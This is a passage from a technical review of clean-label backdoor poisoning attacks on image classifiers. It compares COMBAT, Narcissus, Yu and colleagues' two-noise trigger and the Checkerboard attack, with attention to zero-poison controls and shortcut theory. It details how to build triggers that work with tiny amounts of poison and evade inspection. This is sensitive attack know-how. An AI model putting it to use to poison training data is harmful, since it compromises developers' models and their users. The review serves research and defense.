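| Clean accuracy, unpoisoned model | 94.77% | 85.00% | 79.34% |
| Clean accuracy, poisoned model | 94.58% | 88.60% | 79.41% |
| **ASR, same architecture as surrogate** | **97.73%** | **83.78%** | **99.84%** |
| ASR, MobileNetV2 victim | 98.70% | 88.22% | 99.48% |
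| ASR, VGG13 victim | 97.10% | 80.89% | 97.57% |
| ASR, ViT-Small-8 victim | 87.10% | 23.11% | 99.77% |

The attack transfers well between architectures, except to ViT-Small-8, a transformer, on ImageNet-10. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's 13,000 training images being too few to train a transformer properly. On CelebA, which has more than 160,000 images, the attack success rate against the same transformer was 99.77%.

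A global rate of 5% is very high for a clean-label attack. It means poisoning half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, and on CIFAR-10 it takes a hundred times as many pictures as the main Narcissus experiment. With 25 pictures and a stronger trigger, COMBAT's ASR was 72.31%. An attacker who supplies the whole dataset can easily poison 5% of it, but a single contributor usually can't.

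With half of the target class poisoned, accuracy on that class matters most, but Huynh and colleagues report only overall clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 0.19 points. If the target class accounted for the entire drop, its accuracy fell by about two points, which a developer might not notice. The ImageNet-10 figures are too noisy for this estimate, since the poisoned model scored 3.6 points higher than the clean one. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 500 images, in which 3.6 points is 18 images.

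The alternation also seems to need a fair amount of data. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-ran COMBAT on subsets of the same three datasets with only 100 pictures per class, poisoning 20 pictures of the target class. The ASR was 10.77% on CIFAR-10, 40.89% on ImageNet-10 and 44.77% on CelebA. The CIFAR-10 result is barely evidence of an attack, because clean-label BadNets scored 8.44% in the same test and a weak ten-class classifier mislabels many pictures anyway. Narcissus did worse than COMBAT on CIFAR-10 (6.93%) and ImageNet-10 (14.89%), but much better on CelebA (73.20%).

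Xiang and colleagues compared COMBAT with their own attack, so they had less reason to get the best results from COMBAT, although they say they tuned every method carefully. Their test also cut the number of poisoned images and the data for training the generator at the same time, so it's unclear which cut made COMBAT less effective.

Because the trigger comes from a network, the attacker can adapt it to other goals. Huynh and colleagues gave the generator the desired class as a second input and poisoned images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The attacker could then choose any target class at test time, with an average ASR of 99.07%. Clean accuracy fell to 92.48%, about two points below the unpoisoned model.

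### Backdoor or universal adversarial perturbation?

The avoidance loss raises the question of whether attacks with optimized triggers work because of the poison, or whether the same triggers would fool an unpoisoned model.

In an adversarial attack, the attacker finds features that a model already treats as signs of a class, whereas in a backdoor attack, the attacker introduces such a feature during training (*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, 2020). The paper also notes that the backdoor literature mostly ignores how close the two are. The adversarial perturbation most like a trigger is a universal one, because the attacker can add the same pattern to almost any picture.

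A survey from the same year, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), describes a universal adversarial patch as a "ghost" backdoor that exists even in a clean model. It distinguishes these patches from real backdoor triggers in two ways. An attacker can choose any pattern as a trigger, while a universal patch depends on the model, and triggers usually succeed much more often than patches.

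Optimized triggers undermine both tests because they depend on a model by design, and a strong universal perturbation can have a high success rate on its own. Some clean-label attacks explicitly combine poisoning with adversarial perturbation. *Clean Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020) used a universal adversarial pattern as the trigger, optimized to push other classes toward the target class, and reported an ASR of 82.2%.

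The reliable test is the zero-poison control. Huynh and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, with and without the avoidance loss, on victims of three architectures:

| Avoidance loss | Global poison rate | ASR, PreActResNet-18 victim | ASR, MobileNetV2 victim | ASR, VGG13 victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 5% | 94.72% | 93.91% | 93.17% |
| No | 0% | 91.29% | 92.54% | 79.81% |
| Yes | 5% | 97.73% | 98.70% | 97.10% |
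| Yes | 0% | 6.60% | 13.66% | 4.61% |

Without the avoidance loss, poisoning 2,500 images raised the ASR on the first model by only 3.4 points, so nearly all of the attack's success came from weaknesses that any model trained on this data would have. With the loss, poisoning raised the ASR by 91 points. The ASRs after poisoning were similar, at 94.72% and 97.73%, so they don't show this difference on their own.

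The avoidance loss also worked on architectures other than that of the classifier h. Adversarial noise that fools one network often fools others trained on the same data, so noise that fails on h will often fail on them too. But the figures of 5% to 14% are well above the error rate of an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, which mistakenly puts around 0.5% of other classes' pictures in any given class. Some adversarial effect probably remains, and the blur may also cause some of these errors.

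The loss also raised the ASR with poison by three to five points on each victim, and it's less obvious why. One possible reason is that, without this loss, the generator can do well on its training objective by exploiting existing weaknesses, so there is little pressure on it to find a pattern that the network will learn from poison. Huynh and colleagues don't test this.

COMBAT's control covers one dataset at one noise strength. The main paper gives no zero-poison figure for the 25-picture result, which used a trigger strength of 16/255, or for ImageNet-10 or CelebA.

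### Controls in other attacks

Where other teams have run the control, their results mostly fall between COMBAT's two extremes. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, also trained a U-Net to produce a different trigger for each picture, but against a fixed clean model. They wanted triggers that work to some extent even before poisoning. On ten ImageNet classes, with 5% of the pictures poisoned, the ASR was as follows:

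| Trigger strength | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | 23.49% | 36.10% |
| 15/255 | 41.57% | 85.47% |
| 25/255 | 45.65% | 95.49% |
| 30/255 | 41.40% | 98.98% |

Poisoning added 13 points at the lowest trigger strength and 58 at the highest. So the balance between the two effects can change with trigger strength, and a control at one strength doesn't establish what it is at another.

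Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, for dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training set poisoned. They call a trigger "positive" if it already moves a picture toward the target class on a clean model and "neutral" if it has no such effect. Their positive trigger, which they compute separately for each picture, had an ASR of 74.82% on a clean model and 99.91% on a poisoned one. The BadNets patch, a neutral trigger, had ASRs of 0.52% and 99.87%. Poisoning therefore accounts for about a quarter of the positive trigger's success and nearly all of the patch's.

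Huang and colleagues reasonably see the head start as an advantage for the attacker, since a positive trigger uses what the network learns from clean data anyway. COMBAT's avoidance loss gives up this advantage. Huynh and colleagues justify this partly by saying that standard defenses against adversarial noise would stop an attack that depends on the head start, but the main paper doesn't include an experiment with such a defense.

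*Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) used a universal adversarial perturbation directly as a clean-label trigger. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, it reached an average ASR of 82.43% on ResNet-18. Adjusting the poisoned images with Sleeper Agent's gradient matching raised this to 90.65%. The paper plots the trigger's success without poison alongside its success with different numbers of poisoned images, showing how much each increase in poison adds.

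### Did Narcissus pass this test?

Lederer and colleagues treat Narcissus as a clean-label relative of these universal perturbations, and Huynh and colleagues call it quite similar to an adversarial attack. Zeng and colleagues reported a 0.44% ASR for a clean CIFAR-10 model, but that control probably doesn't settle whether Narcissus works like an adversarial attack.

The same 0.44% appears in a later comparison in the 2022 version, next to a different kind of trigger that Zeng and colleagues had restricted to smooth patterns. Different triggers would be unlikely to give exactly the same rate on a clean model unless none of them had any effect. Here too, they don't say which trigger they applied to the clean model or how strong it was.

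The figure is also roughly what ordinary mistakes would produce without a trigger. The clean model was 95.59% accurate overall and 93.60% accurate on birds, which leaves about 377 errors among the 9,000 test pictures from other classes. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the model would label about 42 of those pictures, or 0.47%, as birds. The same calculation for Tiny-ImageNet gives about 0.18%, and Zeng and colleagues report 0.13%.

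In another experiment, COMBAT tests a defense on models trained with 0%, 0.05% and 0.5% poison. It reports the ASR at 0% as "NA", though that value would have been a natural control.

The 2022 version contains no identifiable zero-poison control for the Narcissus trigger, though Narcissus might still pass one. Zeng's statement on GitHub that the trigger does nothing without poison may well be right. COMBAT's 91.29% isn't direct evidence against it, because COMBAT's generator trained on images of every class and learned to push them across the decision boundary. Narcissus optimizes its trigger using only target-class images and a surrogate trained mostly on other data, which should make it weaker as a pure adversarial attack.

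But Narcissus triples its trigger to 48/255 at test time, nearly five times the strength at which COMBAT's noise fooled clean models. A convincing control would test the amplified trigger on several clean models with different architectures. Until someone publishes one, we can't be sure how much of the 97.36% comes from the 25 poisoned pictures.

### Why the control matters

The no-poison control matters most for claims about very low poison rates. Without the avoidance loss, COMBAT has an ASR of 91.29% with no poison, so its ASR would presumably still be around 91% with 25 poisoned images, or with one. If that result were published without the control, it would look like a record for efficient poisoning even though the poison did almost nothing.

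A company investigating an incident faces the same problem. Suppose its classifier labels every picture with a certain pattern as "airplane", and the company suspects one of its data suppliers. The pattern alone doesn't prove that the data was poisoned, because a model trained on clean data can also have working triggers. In *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) built such triggers from clean training data without interfering with the victim's training. Their average ASR was 98.7% on CIFAR-10 models and 70.3% on ImageNet models. The attacker needs to know part of the training data, and the triggers needn't be faint, since they aren't held to a small perturbation budget. If the company can retrain the model without the suspect supplier's pictures and the pattern still works, that supplier's data is probably not the cause.

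Searching a suspect model for triggers has the same weakness. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) ran ordinary adversarial attacks on backdoored models, aiming for the backdoor's target class, and the attacks often succeeded with patterns other than the original trigger. Some of these patterns may exploit the backdoor, and others may exploit unrelated weaknesses.

Removing poisoned pictures from the training set can stop a real backdoor, but it does nothing about a trigger that works on clean models. Repairing the model afterward has a similar limit. Ge and colleagues report that their poison-free attack kept a high ASR, mostly around 80% or more, after defenses such as pruning and fine-tuning, which had no backdoor to remove.

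The right benchmark for a repair method is therefore the zero-poison rate, which is the trigger's ASR on a model trained without poison. If that rate is 91%, even a perfect repair would leave the ASR near 91%, and the backdoor would seem to have survived if judged by that number alone. For COMBAT with the avoidance loss, the zero-poison rate is about 7%, so a repair that lowers the ASR from 97.73% to about 7% has removed the whole backdoor.

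The avoidance loss could make the attack easier to detect. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) detects backdoored models by computing universal perturbations, which need to change pictures less in a backdoored model than in a clean one. This difference should be larger for a trigger that works only through poison than for one that exploits weaknesses already present in clean models. This is a prediction, because *Universal Soldier* was published before COMBAT appeared.

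## Two attacks whose triggers do not point toward the target class

Two attacks that came after Narcissus use triggers that do not resemble the target class. Zeng and colleagues had blamed the large amounts of poison in earlier clean-label attacks on triggers chosen without regard to that class. If they are right, an attacker who can poison only a few pictures needs a trigger that resembles the target class, as the Narcissus trigger does. The attack in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), instead adds noise that makes target-class pictures look less like their class to a network. Checkerboard, by Yang and colleagues, adds the same fine grid of lighter and darker pixels whichever class the attacker targets.

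### The shortcut explanation

Both attacks fit an idea from research on unlearnable examples, which are pictures whose owner added faint noise before publishing them so that a network trained on them does badly on ordinary pictures. If every cat picture carries one faint pattern and every dog picture another, the network can reach a low training loss from the patterns alone, and training then does little to teach it what cats and dogs look like. Researchers call such an easy cue a shortcut.

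*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) examined the noise from four advanced methods and found it almost linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of the noise values is nearly enough to identify the class. Simple synthetic noise with the same property did as much damage. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, proved that certain random noise, with one pattern per class, makes the altered pictures themselves linearly separable if the pictures or the noise budget are large enough. In their experiments, a budget of 8/255 was enough for two kinds of noise. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) builds unlearnable data using only linear classifiers.

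Linear separability is probably too narrow a definition of a shortcut, however, because *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) reports that noise can make data unlearnable without being linearly separable. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, uses "shortcut" only for patterns made without gradient-based optimization against a network. Checkerboard's grid is a shortcut by that definition, but the noise of Yu and colleagues isn't, because they compute it with gradients. Here, a shortcut is any cue that is much easier to learn than the content of the pictures.

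A backdoor attacker has a harder job than a data owner making images unlearnable, who can alter the whole training set. In a clean-label attack, the network can still learn the target class's ordinary features from its clean images, so it may not learn even an easy cue.

### A bound on the attack's failures

Yu and colleagues start from a theorem. Let α be the target-class poison rate. If the trigger meets three conditions, then with high probability

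share of triggered pictures the victim does not assign to the target class ≤ C × (average training loss) / α + small terms,

where C is a constant and the loss is the victim's cross-entropy on the poisoned training set. A victim that fits its poisoned training data very well will then also obey the trigger on new pictures from other classes, although no such picture was in the training set. The trigger may differ from picture to picture. The conditions are:

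- **Adversarial:** a network trained on clean data gives triggered target-class pictures a low probability of belonging to the target class.
- **Similar:** the noise that the attacker adds to pictures of other classes resembles the noise on target-class pictures. A single pattern for all pictures meets this condition exactly.
- **Shortcut:** poisoning changes the network's probability for the target class by about the same amount whether the input is the trigger alone or a picture carrying it. Yu and colleagues show that this holds, under further assumptions, if the trigger makes the poisoned pictures linearly separable from the clean ones.

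An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions work together. Suppose the target class is "airplane" and the victim assigns that class a probability of 0.98 on a triggered airplane. A clean network assigns it only 0.03 on the same picture because the trigger is adversarial, so poisoning adds 0.95. Because the trigger is a shortcut, poisoning adds nearly as much, say 0.93, when the input is the trigger alone. The trigger for a truck is similar, so poisoning also adds about 0.93 when the input is that trigger alone. By the shortcut condition again, poisoning adds about 0.91 to the airplane probability of a triggered truck. The victim therefore assigns "airplane" a probability of at least about 0.91 on the triggered truck and predicts that class.

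The adversarial condition is the reverse of the Narcissus objective. Narcissus pushes target-class pictures deeper into their class, so a clean network might already give a triggered airplane a 0.99 probability of being an airplane. Poisoning then adds almost nothing to that probability, and the argument fails at its first step. The theorem therefore does not cover a trigger like that of Narcissus, but the attack may still succeed, because Yu and colleagues prove that the conditions are sufficient and not that they are necessary.

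Pushing images out of their class also solves the problem that a network learns little from correctly labeled images. It learns almost as much from an airplane altered this way as from a truck falsely labeled "airplane". Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack did the same to its images, but it used a separate pattern as the test-time trigger. Yu and colleagues make the adversarial noise part of the trigger.

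The theorem is more useful for designing triggers than for predicting success at very low poison rates. Its detailed version multiplies the training loss by 2 and divides it by the global poison rate, so the multiplier is 200 when the attacker poisons 1% of the training set and 4,000 at 0.05%, the rate in the main Narcissus experiment. Another term adds about 0.09 to the bound with 500 poisoned pictures and 0.38 with 25, at roughly 95% confidence, and a further term grows with the complexity of the network. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are complicated and that the bound leaves out the training process, which determines whether a few poisoned pictures are enough for the attack to work.

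### A trigger made of two kinds of noise

To meet all three conditions, Yu and colleagues use different parts of the picture for different purposes. The attacker has a random half of the victim's training set, including pictures of every class, and trains two surrogates on it. One is a small image classifier that undergoes adversarial training, which means it is trained on pictures altered to fool it. The other is a two-layer network that learns to tell altered pictures from clean ones.

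For each picture, the attacker first computes noise that raises the classifier's error on the true class, covering everything except a small region in the upper left corner. In that corner, the attacker computes noise that lowers the two-layer network's error, which makes the picture easier to recognize as altered. The two-layer network trains on pictures with this corner noise, and the noise and the network reinforce each other.

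Keeping the two kinds of noise in separate regions preserves the similarity condition, because the corner then looks much the same in every triggered picture. Adversarial noise depends on the content of each picture, so blending it with the corner noise over the whole picture would make every trigger different.

The attacker uses the same procedure at test time. In an image of a truck, the large region weakens the evidence for "truck" without favoring any particular class, and the corner contains the cue that the victim has learned to associate with "airplane". The attack is slow to prepare. On CIFAR-10, training took 400 minutes for the hardened classifier and 30 minutes for the two-layer network, compared with 120 minutes for the victim.

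Yu and colleagues targeted the first CIFAR-10 class, "airplane", and did not amplify the trigger at test time. A ResNet-18 victim gave these attack success rates, averaged over three runs:

| Perturbation budget | 300 pictures (0.6% of the set, 6% of the class) | 500 pictures (1%, 10%) | 1,000 pictures (2%, 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 14% | 33% | 47% |
| 16/255 | **86%** | **93%** | 94% |
| 32/255 | 98% | 99% | 99% |

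With 500 pictures at 16/255, the same triggers gave 90% and 91% on two other architectures. Results were similar for all ten target classes. Accuracy on clean airplanes fell by only one or two points.

These results are good for an unamplified trigger, but the poison rate isn't very low. Even 300 pictures is twelve times as many as Narcissus used on CIFAR-10, and the success rate drops steeply when the budget is halved. On CIFAR-100, the attack reached a 92% success rate at a global poison rate of 0.8%, which required altering 400 of the 500 pictures in the target class, and clean accuracy fell from 76% to 72%. The attack is evidence that a trigger can work while pushing pictures away from the target class, but not that a few dozen poisoned pictures are enough.

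The study also lacks a proper zero-poison control. Yu and colleagues measured how badly the triggers disrupt a clean network, but not how often it classifies triggered images as "airplane". Because the adversarial part aims at no particular class, the errors might spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, at around 11% each. The poison would then account for most of the 93%, but the spread could be uneven.

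### Testing the three conditions

Yu and colleagues tested the theory by comparing their trigger with simpler ones, each on 500 poisoned pictures. They measured the adversarial condition by a clean network's loss on triggered pictures, where higher is better for the attacker. They measured the shortcut condition by training a small network to separate triggered pictures from clean ones and recording its loss, where lower is better. This loss is the sum of two losses, so random guessing gives about 1.39.

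| Trigger | Clean network's loss | Separation loss | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Budget 16/255* | | | |
| Random noise | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | 2.92 | 0.002 | 51% |
| Adversarial noise only | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% |
| Shortcut noise only | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% |
| Both kinds combined | 6.53 | 0.001 | **93%** |
| *Budget 32/255* | | | |
| Random noise | 6.28 | 0.0001 | 99% |
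| Adversarial noise only | 16.38 | 0.35 | 80% |
| Shortcut noise only | 4.22 | 0.00001 | 93% |
| Both kinds combined | 14.65 | 0.0001 | 99% |

At 16/255, each kind of noise fails on its own for the expected reason. Adversarial noise badly disrupts the clean network, but its separation loss of 1.27 is barely better than guessing, so the victim has no common cue to learn. Shortcut noise is almost perfectly separable but leaves the clean network fairly accurate, so the victim can fit the poisoned airplanes by their ordinary features. Combining them raises the ASR to 93%.

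The design loses its advantage at 32/255. Random noise, the same on every picture, reaches 99%, because noise this strong disrupts a clean network by itself and is also easy to separate. This fits the theory, but it means the elaborate construction matters only when the trigger has to be faint.

The test has some gaps. Adversarial noise at 32/255 differs from picture to picture and still reaches 80%, so similarity between pictures' triggers helps but is not essential. Yu and colleagues also measured the clean network's loss over pictures of all classes, while the theorem's condition concerns only the target class. Most importantly for the comparison with Narcissus, the table includes no trigger optimized to resemble the target class. It supports the three conditions only by comparison with triggers that miss one of them.

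Another experiment helps explain why triggers are often too weak at test time. Yu and colleagues tested the victim network on the triggers alone, against a plain gray background. A ResNet-18 trained on 300 poisoned pictures at 8/255 labeled 93% of these inputs "airplane", although its ASR on triggered photographs was only 14%. They conclude that the network had learned the trigger but that the features of the photographs outweighed it. This is plausible, but they don't report how a clean network labels the same inputs. It might also label a blank gray field "airplane", because many airplane pictures are mostly sky.

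If the conclusion is right, a poisoned network with a low ASR may still have learned the association between the trigger and the target class, and a stronger trigger at test time could raise the ASR.

### Deriving a checkerboard from the statistics of pictures

Yang and colleagues use no surrogate. Their attacker knows only that the task involves natural photographs, and designs the trigger before obtaining any. The attacker needs target-class photographs only to add the trigger to them.

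Their starting point is that a trigger should stand out from the natural variation among pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overall brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2 across pictures, and contrast between neighboring pixels has a standard deviation of 0.02. A trigger that shifts brightness by 0.04 moves a picture by a fifth of a standard deviation, which is lost in the ordinary variation. The same shift in contrast is two standard deviations, which is easy to notice.

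Yang and colleagues measure this with the Fisher discriminant ratio, the squared distance between the averages of two groups divided by the sum of their variances. In the example, the ratio is 0.02 for brightness and 2 for contrast, a hundredfold difference. For a pattern δ added at strength α to every picture, the highest ratio that any weighted sum of pixels can achieve is

(α² / 2) × δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ.

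Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which describes how much each pixel value varies and how the values vary together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives the most weight to directions in which images vary least. The best trigger is therefore the allowed pattern that makes this quantity largest. The formula does not include the target class.

The attacker doesn't know Σ, so Yang and colleagues replace it with a general assumption about photographs. Neighboring pixels tend to have similar values, so sharp changes between neighbors are rare. They also give the trigger the same value in all three color channels, which makes it a pattern of light and dark. Each pixel i gets a number gᵢ between −1 and 1, and the attacker maximizes

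λ × Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β × Σ gᵢ².

The first sum runs over all pairs of pixels that touch horizontally or vertically, and the second over all pixels. λ and β are positive constants. The first sum, which rewards contrast between neighbors, is often called the energy of the pattern.

A grid of two by two pixels shows what happens. It has four neighboring pairs, and with λ and all pair weights set to 1 the energies are:

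| Pattern | Top row | Bottom row | Top pair | Bottom pair | Left pair | Right pair | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **16** |
| Horizontal stripes | +1, +1 | −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Flat | +1, +1 | +1, +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The β term adds 4β to all three patterns, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The same argument works for a picture of any size. No pair can contribute more than 4, because its two values lie between −1 and 1, and the checkerboard reaches 4 on every pair. Only the checkerboard and its reverse, with light and dark swapped, can do this. The result holds for any positive λ, β and pair weights, so the attacker doesn't need to tune anything or estimate anything from data.

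Whether the checkerboard beats stripes depends on which pixels count as neighbors. If diagonal pairs also count, only the stripes gain, because diagonal neighbors in a checkerboard are equal. On a 32 × 32 picture, stripes beat the checkerboard once a diagonal pair carries more than about 52% of the weight of a horizontal or vertical one. Yang and colleagues counted only horizontal and vertical neighbors because that avoids having to set a diagonal weight.

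### Independent theory for low-variance triggers

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) had already reached a similar conclusion about the best direction for a trigger. They proved that if all classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, the most effective fixed trigger of a given length lies along the direction in which clean data vary least. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, even a tiny trigger along it can succeed.

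They also simulated two classes of points in a plane, with most of the variation along the line joining the class centers. The victim most often gave triggered points the attacker's label when the trigger was at right angles to that line. A trigger pointing straight from the other class toward the target class was less effective.

In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for linear models with about as many input values as training examples. They found the same tendency in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. They attribute this to the classifier having little signal along low-variance directions, which leaves little to counteract the trigger.

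Both theories concern dirty-label attacks, in which the false label forces the network to learn some feature that explains the label. Clean-label attacks lack this advantage because their labels are correct. Wang and colleagues also leave open what happens as the share of poisoned data shrinks toward zero, the case at issue here. Their work supports the choice of trigger direction but can't explain why twenty correctly labeled pictures would be enough. Similarly, Yang and colleagues derive which pattern stands out most under their assumptions, but rely on experiments to show that a network learns it.

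### How well the checkerboard works

The trigger adds a fixed amount to the color values of every other pixel and subtracts the same amount from the rest. Yang and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and averaged the results of five runs. IN-100 consists of 100 ImageNet classes, and CelebA-8 sorts celebrity faces into eight classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA-8 | IN-100 |
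|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pictures | 20 | 50 | 20 | 520 |
| Perturbation budget | 10/255 | 10/255 | 10/255 | 16/255 |
| Clean accuracy, unpoisoned model | 94.14% | 76.78% | 79.49% | 70.34% |
| Clean accuracy, poisoned model | 94.55% | 76.66% | 79.24% | 69.94% |
| ASR on unpoisoned model | 5.20% | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| **ASR, no amplification** | **95.72%** | **96.39%** | **100%** | **83.76%** |
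| ASR, trigger amplified 1.5 times | 99.76% | 99.48% | 100% | 98.14% |

The zero-poison control is much clearer than Narcissus's because it uses the same trigger on an unpoisoned model, both with and without amplification. On CIFAR-10, the poison accounts for about 90 of the 95.72 points. The remaining 5.20 points are well above the rate at which an ordinary classifier mistakes other pictures for airplanes, so the grid somewhat disturbs a clean model.

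Yang and colleagues used the same grid with each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target, and the ASR ranged from 90.35% to 96.78%. This is the most direct evidence that a trigger doesn't need to resemble its target class, because a pattern fixed in advance can't resemble airplanes, frogs and trucks all at once.

A single poisoned image out of 50,000 (a global poison rate of 0.002%) gave an ASR of 74.41% on CIFAR-10, or 95.87% when the trigger was amplified to 15/255. After subtracting the zero-poison control, about 69 points of the 74.41% are due to the poisoned image.

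The attack is much harder on IN-100. The 520 poisoned images make up 40% of the target class, and the result is sensitive to that number, since 460 images gave 59.23%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the images' higher resolution and richer texture. An attacker who contributes only a handful of images couldn't carry out this version.

Its effect on the target class is also unclear because Yang and colleagues report only overall clean accuracy, which fell by 0.4 points on IN-100. The drop may well be chance, but with 100 classes of equal size, a 40-point loss in the target class alone would also produce it.

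The type of network matters too. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, four convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, gave ASRs of 89% to 99%. Two transformers, which relate different parts of a picture to one another, were harder to attack:

| Victim | Clean accuracy, 20 pictures | ASR, 20 pictures | ASR, 100 pictures | ASR, 100 pictures, trigger doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
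| CCT | 88.35% | 50.23% | 76.06% | 99.89% |
| ViT-Small | 83.81% | 35.77% | 53.58% | 94.58% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data to learn either the task or the trigger, and Huynh and colleagues explained COMBAT's weak result on a transformer the same way. The results fit that explanation, since the networks with lower clean accuracy also learned the trigger less well.

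The strength of the trigger at test time mattered more than its strength in the poisoned pictures. With 20 CIFAR-10 pictures poisoned at 4/255, the ASR was 37.47% when the test trigger was also 4/255 and 95.92% when it was 10/255. Poisoning at 10/255 and testing at the same strength gave 95.72%, so the stronger poison brought no benefit. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that a network can learn a faint trigger without predicting the target class when the trigger is present.

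Flynn and colleagues found something similar in dirty-label attacks. With the test trigger held fixed, the attack grew stronger and then weaker as they strengthened the trigger in training. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to fit, so the model soon stops learning about the trigger from them. The trigger in the poisoned images can therefore be fainter than the one that later activates the backdoor, which makes the poisoning harder to spot by inspection.

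### Eight patterns compared

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the derivation explains the attack's success by replacing the grid with other patterns, while keeping 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, a budget of 10/255 and no amplification. They computed two of these patterns from the original formula, using the covariance of the 50,000 training images instead of the general assumption about neighboring pixels.

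The energies below come from the simplified formula, with λ and the pair weights set to 1. The β term is omitted because it is the same for every pattern with a listed energy. A 32 × 32 image has 1,984 neighboring pairs. The table gives no energy for the other three patterns because each either is not a strictly two-valued grid shared by all channels or has no simple closed form.

| Pattern | Energy | ASR |
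|---|---|---|
| Random noise | – | 0.64% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise (each pixel randomly light or dark) | about 3,968 | 4.15% |
| Optimized on the true covariance, colors free to differ | – | 10.23% |
| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks | 3,840 | 33.93% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 3,968 | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 3,968 | 84.01% |
| Optimized on the true covariance, same value in all colors | – | 93.48% |
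| **Pixel checkerboard** | **7,936** | **95.72%** |

The checkerboard has the highest energy and the highest ASR, as intended. The pattern optimized on the true covariance also looks like an irregular checkerboard, which suggests that the assumption about neighbors is good.

Below the top of the table, however, energy is a poor predictor of ASR. Salt-and-pepper noise has on average the same energy as stripes, since half of its neighboring pairs differ, but its ASR is far lower. Horizontal and vertical stripes have exactly the same energy, but their ASRs differ by 26 points. The theory fits worst for the pattern optimized on the true covariance with colors free to differ, which is closest to the original formula but reached an ASR of only 10.23%. Restricting this pattern to light and dark raised its ASR by 83 points, so the restriction contributes at least as much as separability.

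One likely reason regular patterns do better is that a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. A filter that detects alternating pixels responds all over a checkerboard, while random noise contains no small pattern that repeats.

Augmentation probably also favors regular patterns. Mirroring a picture with an even number of columns swaps the light and dark squares of the checkerboard, and so does shifting it by one pixel. With the usual random flips and shifts, the victim would train on both versions about equally often, and the average change to each pixel would be close to zero. The derivation assumes that a weighted sum of pixels detects the trigger, but no such sum could then do so reliably. A filter followed by a nonlinear step can still detect the alternation. The derivation therefore leads to a very effective pattern but doesn't fully describe how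 the network learns it.

### What is left for surrogate optimization

Yang and colleagues found that six optimized attacks, including Narcissus, COMBAT and the one by Yu and colleagues, took roughly 17 minutes to 28 hours to prepare, while Checkerboard took less than 0.1 seconds on every dataset. An attacker therefore doesn't need a graphics processor, a surrogate or related pictures, and a defender can't rely on the difficulty of optimization to keep attackers away.

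Checkerboard also disproves the strong form of the claim by Zeng and colleagues, that neglecting the target class is the general reason why earlier attacks needed so much poison. Its trigger has no relation to the target class, yet with 20 pictures, a smaller budget and no amplification, it matched the CIFAR-10 result that Narcissus got from 25 pictures and a tripled trigger. The attack by Yu and colleagues shows that a trigger can even push pictures away from the target class. That attack isn't evidence against surrogates, though, since it trains two of them.

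Optimization can still be useful despite these two attacks, because an attacker can optimize a trigger under almost any constraint, as Zeng and colleagues did with their physical patch. A camera would hardly reproduce a grid that alternates from pixel to pixel, and strong blurring removes it, although a coarser grid with more poison partly gets around the blurring. Checkerboard also needs much more poison on transformers and high-resolution pictures. It is hard to judge from the available comparisons whether optimized triggers do better there, because both teams re-ran Narcissus under conditions that differ from the original ones, and Yang and colleagues did the same with COMBAT.

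Narcissus may work for the same reason as Checkerboard. Its trigger is identical on every poisoned picture and comes from averaging over thousands of birds, so it may be a shortcut that is easy to learn and happens to resemble the target class. Zeng and colleagues credit the resemblance, but their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. One could test this by computing a Narcissus trigger for dogs, adding it to 25 pictures of birds labeled "bird", and measuring how often the victim then answers "bird". If the ASR stayed near 97%, the trigger's ease of learning would explain the attack. If it fell sharply, the direction toward the target class would matter for optimized triggers, even though Checkerboard works without it. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran this test.

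## What the attacker must know about the target class

An attacker always needs some images of the target class to plant the trigger, because those images carry the poison. Designing the trigger also takes data, and the attacks differ in which data they need.

| Attack | Data used to design the trigger | Pictures of the victim's other classes | Models trained beforehand | Who could plausibly do it |
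|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMBAT | The victim's whole training set | All | Trigger generator, surrogate and clean classifier | Someone who sells or publishes the dataset |
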